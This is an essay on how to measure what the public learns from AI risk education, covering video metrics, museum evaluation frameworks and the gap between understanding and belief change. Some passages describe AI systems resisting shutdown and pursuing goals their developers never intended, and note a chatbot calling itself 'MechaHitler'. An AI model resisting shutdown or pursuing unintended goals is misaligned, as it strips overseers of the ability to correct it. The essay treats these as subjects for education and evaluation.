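# Measuring What the Public Learns from AI Risk Education

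## What public AI risk education is, and what measuring its effect means

Public AI risk education explains to people outside the field how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and what anyone might do about it. Nonprofits, museums and independent video makers provide it through videos, books, talks, exhibits, workshops and courses. Most of the audience comes by choice and can leave at any time.

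One of the larger current efforts is AI in Context, a YouTube channel launched in July 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit best known for careers advice. Chana and Floyd wrote in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the channel would "inform, entertain, and energize" viewers about the risks of transformative AI. Its first video dramatised AI 2027, a published scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. Its second described how Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, came to call itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours reported that by early 2026 the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

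A book tour reaches people face to face and on a smaller scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered discussion questions and help for reading groups. Soares was still speaking about the book the following year, at a *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) on 11 March.

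Museums also cover AI risk, though seldom on its own. In September 2025 the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, was showing "Adventures in AI". Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions* (2025) named the AI company Anthropic as the presenting sponsor and reported the museum's assurance that Anthropic had no say in the curation. People can also take online courses such as BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI*, which is free, takes about 90 minutes and has no prerequisites. BlueDot, a nonprofit, says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 across all its courses.

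The book focuses on loss of control, in which developers build systems more capable than people, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. In the worst version of this scenario, everyone dies. BlueDot's longer introductory course, which opens with BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future*, also covers the concentration of power, the gradual disempowerment of people, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The workshop slides in AI Safety Awareness Project's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026) cover job automation and AI companions, which are closer to daily life, alongside loss of control.

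The aims of public AI risk education vary at least as much as the risks it covers. Eric Dimond, who directs exhibits at the Exploratorium, told Axios that the goal was to show how AI works and start conversations, without calling AI good or bad. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, defines outreach as informing and engaging the public to grow the AI safety movement. Wilson tested four short readings on 100 people, then asked how much the reading had changed their concern and their support for regulation, but didn't ask about its content. A visitor who left the Exploratorium with better questions but the same opinions would be a success by Dimond's standard, but would show little change on Wilson's measures. An evaluator therefore has to establish what change a project sought before choosing how to measure it.

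### The chain from money to effect

Projects with different aimsS share a common sequence. Money pays for a video or an exhibit, people see it, some of them change, and that change leads to some change in the world. Evaluators call a written-out version of this sequence a logic model. *Framework for Evaluating Impacts of Informal Science Education Projects* (Allen, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) gives the standard names for its parts. Inputs are the resources, and activities are the work they pay for. Outputs are the immediate results, usually given as numbers, and outcomes are what participants "do, think or feel" as a result. Attendance is an output because it describes what a project delivered, and it stays the same whether visitors left enlightened, confused or bored.

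Funding for this chain is growing. In July 2026, BlueDot Impact's *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* reported more than $200,000 in grants to AI safety creators over six months, which the organisation hoped to triple by the end of the year. The change hoped for at the end of the chain tends to be political. The AI Safety Awareness Project describes its own chain as knowledge, opinion and voice. In Wilson's longer chain, public concern puts pressure on governments, governments slow the development of AI, and safety researchers gain time.

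Projects often set out a chain like this and then define success by a step in the middle. In *Increasing public awareness of AI risks and benefits through in-person, interactive experiences*, a proposal on Manifund, the researcher Justin Shenk asked donors for between $39,000 and $54,000 to put on a pop-up AI Safety Museum in Berlin in November 2026. Visitors would try to interrupt a running AI system, and would guess how many years remain until machines can do various jobs, then compare their guesses with expert forecasts. Shenk's theory is that the exhibition will raise public awareness of the obstacles to preventing catastrophe. His criteria for the pilot are 500 visitors in person, 1,000 "high-value people" online, a documented template that other museums can copy, and at least two further placements agreed or under serious discussion. The pilot could meet all of these criteria without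 any visitor learning anything. Similarly, BlueDot awards its certificate for completing the course, but presents it as showing that learners understand what AI can do now and where it is heading.

*Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, posted on 24 December 2025, estimates that the team's first two videos cost about $160,000 and $174,000, including staff time. By then, the videos had 8.9 million and 2.7 million views, respectively. The team acknowledges that it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what anyone does. When a reader asked what the team was evaluating for, it replied that it had no end metric yet and that this was its biggest open question.

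### One video, followed along the chain

Suppose a small team spends $50,000 on a 20-minute video and gets 400,000 views. The average view lasts 33 per cent of the running time, in line with the 29 and 35 per cent that AI in Context reported for its first two videos. That is 6.6 minutes per view, or 44,000 hours in total. The platform provides these figures for free, and the team can calculate that it paid 12.5 cents per view, or about $1.14 per hour watched.

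Suppose the team most wants viewers to learn that an AI system might resist being switched off simply because it cannot finish its task once it is off. The explanation starts at minute 12, when 100,000 viewers remain. This figure counts each view as a separate person, which can overstate the audience. Suppose also that if all 100,000 were asked to explain the idea in their own words, 55,000 could.

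Suppose a video about AI risk costs $50,000, and a few weeks after its release 55,000 of its viewers can explain the idea it teaches. People who click on such a video have often watched others, and in this example 40,000 of them could already explain the idea before watching. The other 15,000 learned it during those weeks. If 5,000 of those would have learned it anyway, from a news story or a friend, the video caused 10,000 people to learn the idea, at $5 each.

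Another video could have the same budget, views and minutes watched but teach only 500 people, at $100 each, because the explanation was muddled or because nearly everyone watching already knew the material. The totals would not distinguish the two videos. Some analysts adjust the totals, as *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* does with its quality-adjusted viewer minutes, but getting from 400,000 to 10,000 requires finding out what the viewers know. The 10,000 is only the fourth link, and it doesn't show how many of those people then did anything or whether it mattered.

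### Informal learning and summative evaluation

People who evaluate museums, zoos and science television met these difficulties decades ago. They call the learning that people choose for themselves outside school informal learning. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research and science education, described it as "voluntary, self-directed, and lifelong" in *A Report on the Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Informal Science Education Program* (1998).

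A summative evaluation studies whether a finished project had its intended effects. Other kinds of evaluation help the makers while they can still change the project. Front-end evaluation measures what the audience already knows before work begins, formative evaluation tests drafts on real people, and remedial evaluation allows small repairs to something nearly done. AI in Context does a version of remedial evaluation when it swaps titles and thumbnails after a launch and keeps the ones that perform best. This helps attract viewers but doesn't measure what they learn, as a summative study would.

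The National Science Foundation came to expect more than attendance figures from the projects it funded. Its 1998 report, which an outside contractor prepared, included attendance among the evidence that the programme was meeting its goals, estimating that 2.2 million people had seen *What Makes Music?*, a touring exhibit on the physics of sound, at 18 museums. The agency rewrote its call for proposals during the following decade. By 2008, Allen and colleagues report, applicants had to begin with the effects they intended to have on their audience and include a summative evaluation that went beyond "numbers reached". The agency also sorted those effects into categories, such as knowledge, attitude and behaviour. Summative evaluations still varied widely in what they measured, few standard instruments existed, and the agency found it hard to compare projects.

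### The counterfactual

The 5,000 people in the invented example who would have learned the idea anyway are the hardest to identify. To subtract them, an evaluator needs to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the project. Nobody can observe this, because one person cannot both watch a video and not watch it. Evaluators can instead compare people's knowledge before and after the project, although it may have risen for unrelated reasons. They can also compare participants with similar people who did not take part, but the two groups may have differed from the start.

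Allen and colleagues use a made-up museum exhibit on hybrid cars to show how a comparison changes the interpretation of a result. The museum tells half of its members about an accompanying podcast. Later, 55 per cent of the members who had access to the podcast can name a practical benefit of a hybrid engine, compared with 40 per cent of those who never heard about it. The difference of 15 points, rather than the 55 per cent, measures the podcast's effect. The podcast has almost no effect on whether members look into buying a hybrid, which 8 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second do.

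Sometimes no usable comparison exists. Alan Friedman, who edited the framework, recalls helping to create a science museum in a capital city and wondering how to measure its effect on the population's knowledge of science. He could have compared the city with one that had no new museum, but cities differ in wealth, culture, schools and television. A proper experiment would have meant building museums in a large number of randomly chosen cities. Friedman was trained as a physicist and liked controlled trials, but he gave up on the idea. Measuring how a video with 10 million views changed a country's understanding of AI risk poses much the same problem.

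### Audiences that choose for themselves

Audiences for public education on AI risk are harder to study than a school class because people attend by choice, have different educational backgrounds, and can leave before the end.

Audiences for AI risk education select themselves. 80,000 Hours announced its AI 2027 video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, and many of the first viewers came from that list. They had already signed up to hear from an organisation that writes about AI risk, and would probably outscore the general public on a quiz about it even if the video had taught them nothing. The same caution applies to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed people at the Harvard talk and matched the before and after answers of 89 of them. All 89 had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had stayed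 to fill in the second form.

Audience members also arrive with different knowledge. At the same talk, a programmer may pick up a point about policy while a retired nurse learns that engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. Allen and colleagues write, "People learn different things, not just different amounts." A short quiz on one fact could miss what both of them learned.

Audiences are also free to leave. An average view of 29 per cent means that many people never reached the later parts of the argument, and a visitor to an exhibition may walk past the one display that carries its main idea. An evaluator can pay people to watch to the end, but paid viewers are not the audience the makers will have in real life.

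The last difficulty is that people learn from many sources at once. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument came out as a book in September 2025. Early in 2026 AI in Context made its third video about it, and in March Soares presented it at Harvard. A clip from that talk then went viral on TikTok, according to MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch*. A student who could explain the argument that summer might have learned it from any or all of these sources, or from someone they knew.

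A federal review that Allen and colleagues quote argued that informal education is hard to evaluate for similar reasons, and added that many projects are too small to justify an expensive study. For example, a pop-up museum with $54,000 cannot spend much of it on finding and testing people who didn't visit.

### The kinds of evidence

Evaluators can use seven main kinds of evidence. Counts record how many people came, watched or bought a copy, and how long they watched. In observation, researchers note what visitors do at an exhibit and what they say to one another. In self-reports, people say what they think they learned or how they think they changed. In tests, people have to show what they know, often once before the experience and once after it. In delayed follow-ups, researchers return to the same people months or years later. Population surveys cover a sample of a whole city or country,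 including people who never came across the project. In experiments, researchers choose at random who sees the message, then compare those people with others who did not see it.

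## What counts as understanding: outcome frameworks and the dispute over them

An evaluator can use any of these kinds of evidence to look for new knowledge, a new interest or a changed opinion, but must first decide which of these outcomes would count as success. Museums and science centres in the United States and Britain often use one of three published lists of outcomes to decide. Public bodies funded all three in the 2000s, when governments were pressing museums and science projects to show what they achieved.

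### Three lists of outcomes

The National Science Foundation's list grew out of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which created a council to review every federal programme in science and technology education. The agencies involved needed common categories for the effects of informal projects. Westat, a research company, had already sorted the effects described in a sample of the foundation's projects. According to *The NRC and NSF frameworks for characterizing learning in informal settings* (Allen and Bonney, 2012), staff of the foundation and Westat built the categories from that work, and Allen and colleagues defined them in the 2008 framework.

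The foundation's five main categories are broad. "Awareness, knowledge or understanding" covers what participants consciously know and can put into their own words, on the day or long afterwards. "Engagement or interest" covers excitement and involvement, even if brief. "Attitude" covers more settled outlooks, such as empathy for animals or a position on stem cell research. "Behaviour" covers what people go on to do in the long run, which matters most to environmental and health projects. "Skills" covers abilities people learn or practise, such as using a microscope, predicting a result or making an argument. A further heading, "Other", covers effects that don't fit these categories, such as creativity. Applicants pick the few categories that suit their project and name the evidence that would show success.

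The foundation also paid for the six strands in the National Research Council's *Learning Science in Informal Environments* (2009). A committee of scholars wrote them after reviewing the research on how people learn science outside school. An earlier council report had described school science in four strands, and the committee added two, on interest and identity, which are numbers 1 and 6 below. In informal settings, according to the committee, learners:

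1. feel excitement and interest, and want to know more about the natural and physical world;
2. come to understand, remember and use scientific ideas, explanations, arguments and facts;
3. handle things, test them, ask questions, make predictions and observe;
4. reflect on how science produces knowledge, and on how they themselves learn;
5. take part in scientific activities with other people, using the language and tools of science;
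6. come to think of themselves as people who know about science, use it and sometimes add to it.

Allen and Bonney point out that the strands start with verbs and describe what learners do, whereas the foundation's categories are nouns and describe a project's results. A researcher could observe Strand 3 while a child is still at the exhibit. Strand 6 takes longer to observe because people build an identity through many experiences over weeks, months or years.

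Resource, the public body for museums, archives and libraries, commissioned Britain's list from researchers at the University of Leicester. Hooper-Greenhill, Dodd and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring the Outcomes and Impact of Learning in Museums, Archives and Libraries*, needed a list that would suit a county record office as well as a national museum. They tried it in 15 institutions, and a public web toolkit followed in 2004. Their five Generic Learning Outcomes are knowledge and understanding; skills; attitudes and values; enjoyment, inspiration and creativity; and activity, behaviour and progression. Visitors supply the evidence in interviews or on comment cards, and staff sort their remarks under the five headings. For example, when a library user who was learning to use a computer wrote that it was now "an accessory for living", the researchers filed the remark under behaviour.

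The closest matches between the three lists are as follows.

| NSF categories | Six strands | Generic Learning Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, knowledge or understanding | 2: ideas and explanations | Knowledge and understanding |
| Engagement or interest | 1: excitement and interest | Enjoyment, inspiration and creativity |
| Attitude | 6: identity | Attitudes and values |
| Behaviour | No equivalent | Activity, behaviour and progression |
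| Skills | 3: testing and observing; 5: taking part with others | Skills |
| No equivalent | 4: reflecting on science and on learning | Partly under skills |

The pairing of the two American lists follows the National Research Council's *Surrounded by Science* (2010). Friedman (2012), who had edited the foundation's framework, paired them differently in *Attitudes of Stakeholders towards Assessment in the Informal Science Education Realm*, matching behaviour with reflecting on science and attitude with taking part in it. Even people who knew the lists well did not match them the same way.

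All three lists put hearing of an idea and understanding it under one heading. Someone who has only heard that AI might be dangerous could count as a success in "awareness, knowledge or understanding", and so could someone who can explain how the danger would arise. A project that aims for understanding has to set a stricter standard. A reasonable one is that people can state the idea correctly, give the reasons for it and apply it to an unfamiliar case.

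### Whether results can be added up

The foundation wanted its categories to provide a common vocabulary and to organise a database its staff were building. With it, they could sort hundreds of projects by effect and report on the programme as a whole. In 2010, the National Research Council similarly argued that without shared outcomes and methods, researchers can hardly show that learning builds up from one experience to the next. In *Assessment Practices in Informal Science*, Kim and Cannady also call for assessments that serve both research and practice.

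The list did spread in Britain. Brown, in *A Critique of Generic Learning Outcomes*, reports that about half of the country's museums were using an evaluation framework based on it within two years. In Graham's survey for *Evidencing the impact of the GLOs* (2013), 24 of the 30 museums in a government funding scheme responded, and about three quarters of those thought the outcomes had given museums a shared language for talking about learning. The Leicester researchers who devised the outcomes commissioned Graham's study, but its interviews include practical examples. The National Museum of Scotland used the outcomes to plan 16 new galleries and found that doing so got curators and education staff talking about visitors early on.

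A shared language helps with planning, but it does not make results comparable. Allen and Bonney give the example of "attitude", which might mean attitude to crocodiles in one project and attitude to pseudoscience or to a scientific career in another. AI education would have the same problem. If an exhibit made visitors more comfortable with chatbots and a talk made its audience more worried about them, evaluators would record both as a change in attitude, and the combined total would be meaningless.

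The methods differ as well as the subjects. Allen and colleagues accept both direct tests and people's own reports, so a quiz score and a ticked box saying "I learned a lot" can both be recorded as evidence of knowledge. Outcomes can also be hard to sort into categories. When Allen and colleagues work through four goals for an imagined science project for girls, two goals fall into the same category and one fits two categories. Some staff at the British pilot sites put remarks under the wrong outcome or under several, and most of the pilot reports contained no conclusions based on the evidence of learning collected.

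Even when learning outcomes are sorted correctly, one category can combine different kinds of learning. The *Generic Learning Outcomes Checklist* (2023) from NCCPE, a British centre for public engagement, lists both making sense of something and knowing how museums and archives operate under "knowledge and understanding". A visitor who grasps an argument and a visitor who learns how to order a document would each add one to the count for that category.

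Allen and Bonney suggest a narrower comparison, in which outside evaluators measure change across a group of projects with similar goals, such as all those that hope to make people better stewards of an ecosystem. AI educators could do this with little effort. If five videos and two talks all explain why a system might resist being switched off, their makers could agree on three questions about that idea and ask them of every audience. The results would still depend partly on who watched or attended, but they would all concern understanding of the same idea.

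### What the categories leave out

People seldom visit a museum to achieve an outcome. Friedman notes that they talk about entertainment, time with their families, or being the kind of person who loves aeroplanes or birds. A National Research Council committee, in passages reprinted by Australian Science Communicators (2013), argued that a narrow focus on academic results conflicts with how people learn at home, with friends or on a day out. It wanted assessments to cover all six strands, give valid evidence of learning, and preserve the free choice that attracts people.

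Later lists include more of what visitors value. Some museum staff in Graham's study complained that the British outcomes missed social effects. The American study behind the MOMSI Project's *Museum Toolkit*, which worked with 38 museums between 2020 and 2023, measured such effects directly, including stronger relationships and better health and well-being. In 2026 the Group for Education in Museums added sensory engagement to the British list as a sixth outcome, partly for people whose learning is not mainly verbal, according to the Museums Association's *We need a shared language to expand access and communicate the value of museums* (2026). Each addition makes a list fairer to visitors, but a museum that adopts a new outcome has no earlier figures for comparison.

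Brown makes the more damaging criticism that the British outcomes measure things that go along with learning, such as enjoyment, rather than measuring learning directly. The closest they come is recording what people say about their own learning. Among 29,701 pupils who had contact with museums, 77 per cent of the older ones agreed that the visit had given them a better understanding of the subject, but nobody had asked them to demonstrate it. In another set of museum programmes that Brown cites, 70 per cent of teachers judged that their pupils had learned a lot about the topic, but only 47 per cent of pupils aged seven and over said the same of themselves. Such answers are easy to collect and usually flattering, so museums have little reason to look further.

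Hooper-Greenhill and colleagues argued that visitors can judge their own learning but a museum cannot, because it does not know what they knew when they arrived. For the same reason, they thought it would be wrong to set visitors targets. This is a good reason not to mark every visitor against a syllabus, but a weaker reason not to test anyone, because a museum can ask a sample of visitors what they already know as they arrive. The reasoning also applies poorly to a talk or a video, whose makers have usually chosen one argument and know quite well what they hope the audience will take from it.

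Brown wants designers to decide what kind of experience to offer, such as exploring a collection or debating with other people, and to test drafts on volunteers before spending most of the money. In Brown's example, a gallery wants visitors to understand that historical sources are partial, so it has them compare several accounts of the same events. The approach would suit a subject on which informed people disagree. The gallery would still need to check whether visitors who compared the accounts understood that the sources are partial.

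Another complaint, made by Sacco, Falk and Bell (2014) in *Informal Science Education*, is that the usual methods look for "vertical" gains, from low knowledge to high, when people who choose to attend often know a good deal already. Their learning is more often "horizontal", in which they connect things they knew separately or see a familiar idea in a new setting. A test of basic facts would show almost no change and make a good project look useless. In the foundation's framework, Allen and colleagues do allow for this, saying that reinforcing knowledge, practising a skill or clarifying an attitude can count as an effect even when no score goes up. But an evaluator has to write harder questions to detect it, for instance by asking people to apply the idea to an unfamiliar case.

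King, Steiner and colleagues, in *Highlighting the value of evidence-based evaluation*, argued in 2015 that few institutions have the money, staff or expertise for rigorous studies of impact, and that modest local evaluation still gives them useful advice. Jensen, in *Highlighting the value of impact evaluation*, replied that they had set up a straw man, a version of impact evaluation that nobody could achieve, and had overrated simple feedback. Jensen thought institutions could use impact evaluation far more widely, and that its purpose is to improve their work, not to advertise it. King and colleagues are surely right about budgets. But asking better questions adds little to the cost, and a small team that has ten minutes with 50 people can use that time to find out whether they followed the argument.

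### One talk, five outcomes

Suppose a speaker gives a one-hour public talk on why an AI system trained for one goal might pursue another. The speaker describes a program that plays a simple video game. In training, it earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the course. A program that learned to seek the coin and one that learned only to go right would earn the same reward, so nobody can tell from the score which one the training produced until someone moves the coin. The speaker then argues that this uncertainty would matter much more in a highly capable system, because its developers could not test every situation in advance.

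The table gives one measurable outcome for each of the foundation's categories, with invented targets for an audience of 100.

| Category | Outcome | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, knowledge or understanding | 60 people can explain why a perfect training score leaves the goal uncertain, and can say what might go wrong with a delivery robot that has only ever served houses with red doors | Written answers, marked by someone who does not know whether each came from before or after the talk |
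| Engagement or interest | 30 people stay for an optional half-hour discussion | A head count |
| Attitude | More people than before believe that someone without technical training can weigh arguments about AI safety | The same question before the talk, after it and two months later |
| Behaviour | Within two months, 10 people have asked an employer, school or supplier how an AI product performs in unfamiliar conditions | A follow-up message asking whom they asked and what answer they got |
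| Skills | 40 people can design a test that would tell apart two goals a trained system might have | A new example on paper, with no hints |

The red doors matter because the talk doesn't mention them. A listener who has only memorised the story of the coin will be stuck, while one who has understood it will see that the robot may have learned to look for red doors instead of the right address. To show the skill, the listener must also think of changing the colour of a door, as the researcher in the story thought of moving the coin.

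Some of these measures are weaker than others. People might stay for the discussion just to avoid the rain. They might also exaggerate what they did afterwards, since, as Allen and colleagues warn, people tend to tell researchers what they think researchers want to hear. The follow-up therefore asks for the name of the person they spoke to. The speaker should not attempt all five outcomes. The framework recommends aiming for a few, and an hour's talk could reasonably cover only the knowledge and the skill.

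An evaluator using the other lists would look for somewhat different things. Under Strand 4, the evaluator would focus on whether listeners saw how the researcher found out what the program had learned, arguably the most important idea in the talk. An evaluator using the British outcomes would more likely ask people what they had got from the evening, and would classify "I didn't realise they train these things and then have to find out what they've got" as knowledge and understanding. Such an open question could also reveal outcomes the speaker never planned, such as a listener going home and explaining the coin to her son.

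Filling in the attitude row required a choice that the framework leaves open, since the speaker could equally have aimed to make people more worried about AI or less worried. Allen and colleagues mention attitudes toward stem cell research without saying which way a project should shift them. A foundation that supports many kinds of project can leave that choice to its applicants, but an evaluator of AI risk education has to address it because experts would disagree about the answer.

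### Right answers when experts disagree

Evaluators can check what visitors learn from an exhibit on gravity against what physicists agree on, but they can't do the same for the size of the risk from AI, because experts disagree about it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea.

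It is therefore important to separate understanding from belief shift, a change in what someone thinks is true or likely. Either can happen without the other. One listener might follow every step of the talk about the coin and conclude that developers will catch such faults in testing. Another might think the speaker meant that computers are coming to hate people and leave frightened, having changed her opinion more than the first listener but understood less.

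A question about AI risk can test whether people know an argument and the main objection to it, know about documented events, or know how far experts disagree. It can also measure what people have concluded themselves. An evaluator marking the answers has to treat these four kinds of question differently.

People can describe an argument correctly or incorrectly whether or not it is sound. A student can accurately explain a famous proof that God exists without believing it. A correct account of the talk's argument includes the claims that good behaviour in training fits more than one goal and that the difference between those goals may appear only in new conditions. It also includes an objection, perhaps that developers can test a system widely and retrain it when it goes wrong. Choosing the main objection is partly a matter of judgement, so an evaluator could ask two people who accept the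 argument and two who reject it to write the marking guide together, and drop any item on which they cannot agree.

Questions about documented events also have right answers, as long as they cover only what happened. For example, Grok did call itself "MechaHitler". Whether that episode is evidence of how a much more powerful system would behave is a matter of interpretation, and belongs with the arguments. Questions about events are the easiest to write and mark, so they can easily make up too much of a quiz. The National Research Council warned against assessments that test only recall of facts, and a viewer could remember every detail of the Grok story without being able to explain why anyone thinks it matters.

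How much experts disagree is also a matter of fact, though it changes over time. If a survey found that half of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent and a tenth put it above 50, then "nearly all experts expect catastrophe" and "no serious expert is worried" would both be wrong answers. The question would have to name the survey and its year, because the figures depend on whom the surveyors counted as experts and how they worded the survey. A better question would also ask why experts differ. The council's committee says that background assumptions and judgements come into play in scientific debate, and someone who knows which assumptions divide Hinton from LeCun understands the subject better than someone who can recite a percentage. A project with a strong view of its own is more likely to leave out questions about disagreement than any of the other three kinds.

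Evaluators cannot mark a verdict in the same way. It may one day prove true or false, but they have no answer to mark it against today. The experts' average is not a substitute, because by that standard Hinton and LeCun would both have failed to understand AI risk. Evaluators can record people's verdicts and report them separately from knowledge scores, along with how many people moved in each direction. If 20 listeners in 100 become more worried and 20 become less worried by the same amount, the average does not change, though 40 people have changed their minds.

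### When the aim is to change minds

Many organisations that teach the public about AI risk want to change people's verdict on that risk. The Harvard survey and Wilson's questions both measured verdicts. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone could fairly say that this is the proper measure, because worried voters can press a government to act whether or not they can explain how a trained system might acquire the wrong goal. People usually judge an anti-smoking campaign by whether smokers quit, not by whether they can describe how tar damages a cell.

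This aim is legitimate, and the frameworks leave room for it under attitude and behaviour. But Allen and Bonney observe that a category meant for conservation behaviour may go beyond science education and towards a public service campaign. When a campaign persuades smokers that smoking kills, they also gain knowledge, because doctors settled that question long ago. Experts are still arguing about AI risk, and whether a shift in belief about it is a gain in knowledge depends on who is right. An advocate who is sure of the answer can count the shift as progress, but cannot expect a less certain evaluator or funder to call it learning.

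Measuring changed verdicts also creates a practical problem for advocates, because a false claim can change a mind as easily as a true one, and sometimes more easily. If two videos raise concern by the same amount, they score the same, even if one did so with an invented disaster. An advocacy group that relied on this measure could fund misleading work for years and might learn of the problem only when a critic exposed it.

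Advocates can avoid this without giving up their aim by asking people for their reasons as well as their conclusions. Hooper-Greenhill and colleagues define attitudes and values to include the ability to give reasons for one's viewpoint, which an evaluator can mark whatever the person's view. After the talk about the coin, each listener could say how worried they are, explain the argument and give the best objection to it. Suppose 30 of the 100 listeners have become more worried, and 12 of those 30 can both explain the argument and give the objection. The argument may have persuaded those 12. Something else made the other 18 more worried, and the speaker would benefit from finding out what.

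## Counts of viewers and minutes watched

YouTube and TikTok count viewers and minutes watched from the moment a video is posted, and they share the results with its makers for free. For most AI risk videos, these counts are the first, and often the only, evidence of any effect.

### What platforms record

A view means that a video began to play. Three views may come from three people, or from one person who played the video three times. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short (a brief vertical video) starts or repeats, so some of those views come from people scrolling past. Channel owners can see an estimate of how many separate people watched, but outsiders can't.

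Watch time is the total number of minutes played. Dividing it by the number of views gives the length of the average view, and dividing that by the length of the video gives the share watched. If a 30-minute video has an average view of 10 minutes, everyone may have left at minute 10, or a third of the viewers may have finished it while the rest left at once. A retention curve, which shows how many viewers remain at each moment, distinguishes these two cases. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interviews and short clips about AI safety, wrote in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) that his most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views. About 18 per cent of viewers remained at the halfway point and 10 per cent at the end, although TikTok also put the share who had watched all of it at 15.5 per cent, and neither figure measures whether those people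 were listening.

The click-through rate is the share of people shown a video's title and thumbnail who click. It depends on the title and thumbnail and on who the platform shows them to. The rate for AI in Context's video about AI 2027 rose after the launch, and the team concluded that viewers who came through YouTube liked the video even more than the newsletter readers who had come first. But the team was also testing new titles and thumbnails during that time, and better ones could also have raised the rate.

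Likes and comments come from a small minority of viewers. The AI 2027 video had 35,000 comments, or one for every 250 views. A researcher could read the comments to look for misunderstandings, but the people who write them are unlikely to be typical viewers. Makers can also buy views by paying YouTube to promote a video. Trazzi suggested checking for this by comparing likes with views. He estimated that a podcast episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a twentieth to a fortieth of the likes it would have if those viewers had found it themselves.

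### Two videos compared

The AI in Context team expected its first video, about AI 2027, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and it got 8.9 million. By the team's December 2025 retrospective, people had spent 1.4 million hours watching that video and 419,000 hours watching the one about MechaHitler. The team put the cost per hour watched at 11 cents for the AI 2027 video and 39 cents for the MechaHitler video. The AI 2027 video also brought in four times as many subscribers.

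The MechaHitler video did better on other measures. A larger share of people who saw its thumbnail clicked on it, viewers watched more of it, and 5.7 per cent of views led to a like, compared with about 4 per cent for AI 2027. The team thought the video had spread less because people shared it less in group chats and on social media, and because its story trailed off. A funder deciding which kind of video to support could not tell from these figures which one had taught people more.

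The team also didn't know what a good figure would be. It asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which answered that viewers watch an average of 40 to 50 per cent of a solid long video. Both videos fell well short of that, but the team doubted the benchmark. One reader pointed out that the percentage watched is naturally lower for long videos, and that an average view of 10 minutes or more was impressive.

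The retrospective also compares the value of an hour of watching with that of an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the organisation most wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but most of them would never have found the website. The team concluded that an hour of watching might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. At 11 cents per hour watched, that is equivalent to paying between 33 cents and $33 for an hour of reading. The team argued that even the worst case compared well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile. That is a fair defence of the spending, but the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom because nobody had surveyed the viewers.

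### Vanity metrics

Eric Ries, an American entrepreneur, popularised the term "vanity metrics" in blog posts from 2009 and in his book *The Lean Startup* (2011). He criticised young companies that judged themselves by total registered users, a number that can only go up, even if most of those users never come back. He preferred "actionable" metrics, which connect a result to something the company did, so that its staff know whether to do it again. A video's total views have the same flaw as total registrations, because they will be higher next year whether or not any new viewers understand the video.

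In public education, a vanity metric is a number that rises with activity or publicity but doesn't show whether the aim is being met. Whether a number is a vanity metric therefore depends on the aim. A channel funded by advertising earns income from views. Views were also useful to AI in Context at first because, as a team member explained in the forum discussion, the team was still finding out whether it knew how to make good videos. But if its aim is for viewers to understand how AI might become dangerous, the 8.9 million views are almost no evidence of whether it has succeeded.

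### Weighting the minutes

In September 2025 two people who help to fund AI safety videos tried to improve on plain counts. Austin Chen works at Manifund, the website where Shenk sought money for the Berlin museum, and Marcus Abramovitch, who manages a cryptocurrency fund, gives out grants there. They admired GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its estimates of how much good a donation does, and wanted something similar for AI safety. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* compares channels by the quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) they produce for each dollar:

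QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes watched. Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel, and assumed that the average viewer watched 33 per cent of each video, a figure based on conversations with creators. Where creators sent their own data, he used that instead. He first assumed 50 per cent for the channel AI Species, but Drew Spartz, who runs it, told him that 30 to 35 per cent was more realistic.

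The other three terms are judgements, and each has its own scale.

The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world, and higher for someone with more influence, money or talent. Abramovitch expected most audiences to have weights between 1 and 10, but suggested that an audience of only the President of the United States might deserve a weight of a billion.

Fidelity is meant to capture how important a video's message is and how well it gets across. Abramovitch's standard was the average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If Abramovitch would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of an average Miles video, the other video has a fidelity of 0.5.

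Alignment runs from 1, for the message the scorer most wants to spread, to −1, for its exact opposite. A scorer who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might score −1, so its total would fall as more people watched it.

Abramovitch calculated a channel's cost by adding its spending to the value of unpaid work, at roughly the market rate, and subtracting any income. He estimated that the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, for example, had cost $750,000 and earned $500,000. Subtracting that income triples its minutes per dollar without any change in the time people spent watching.

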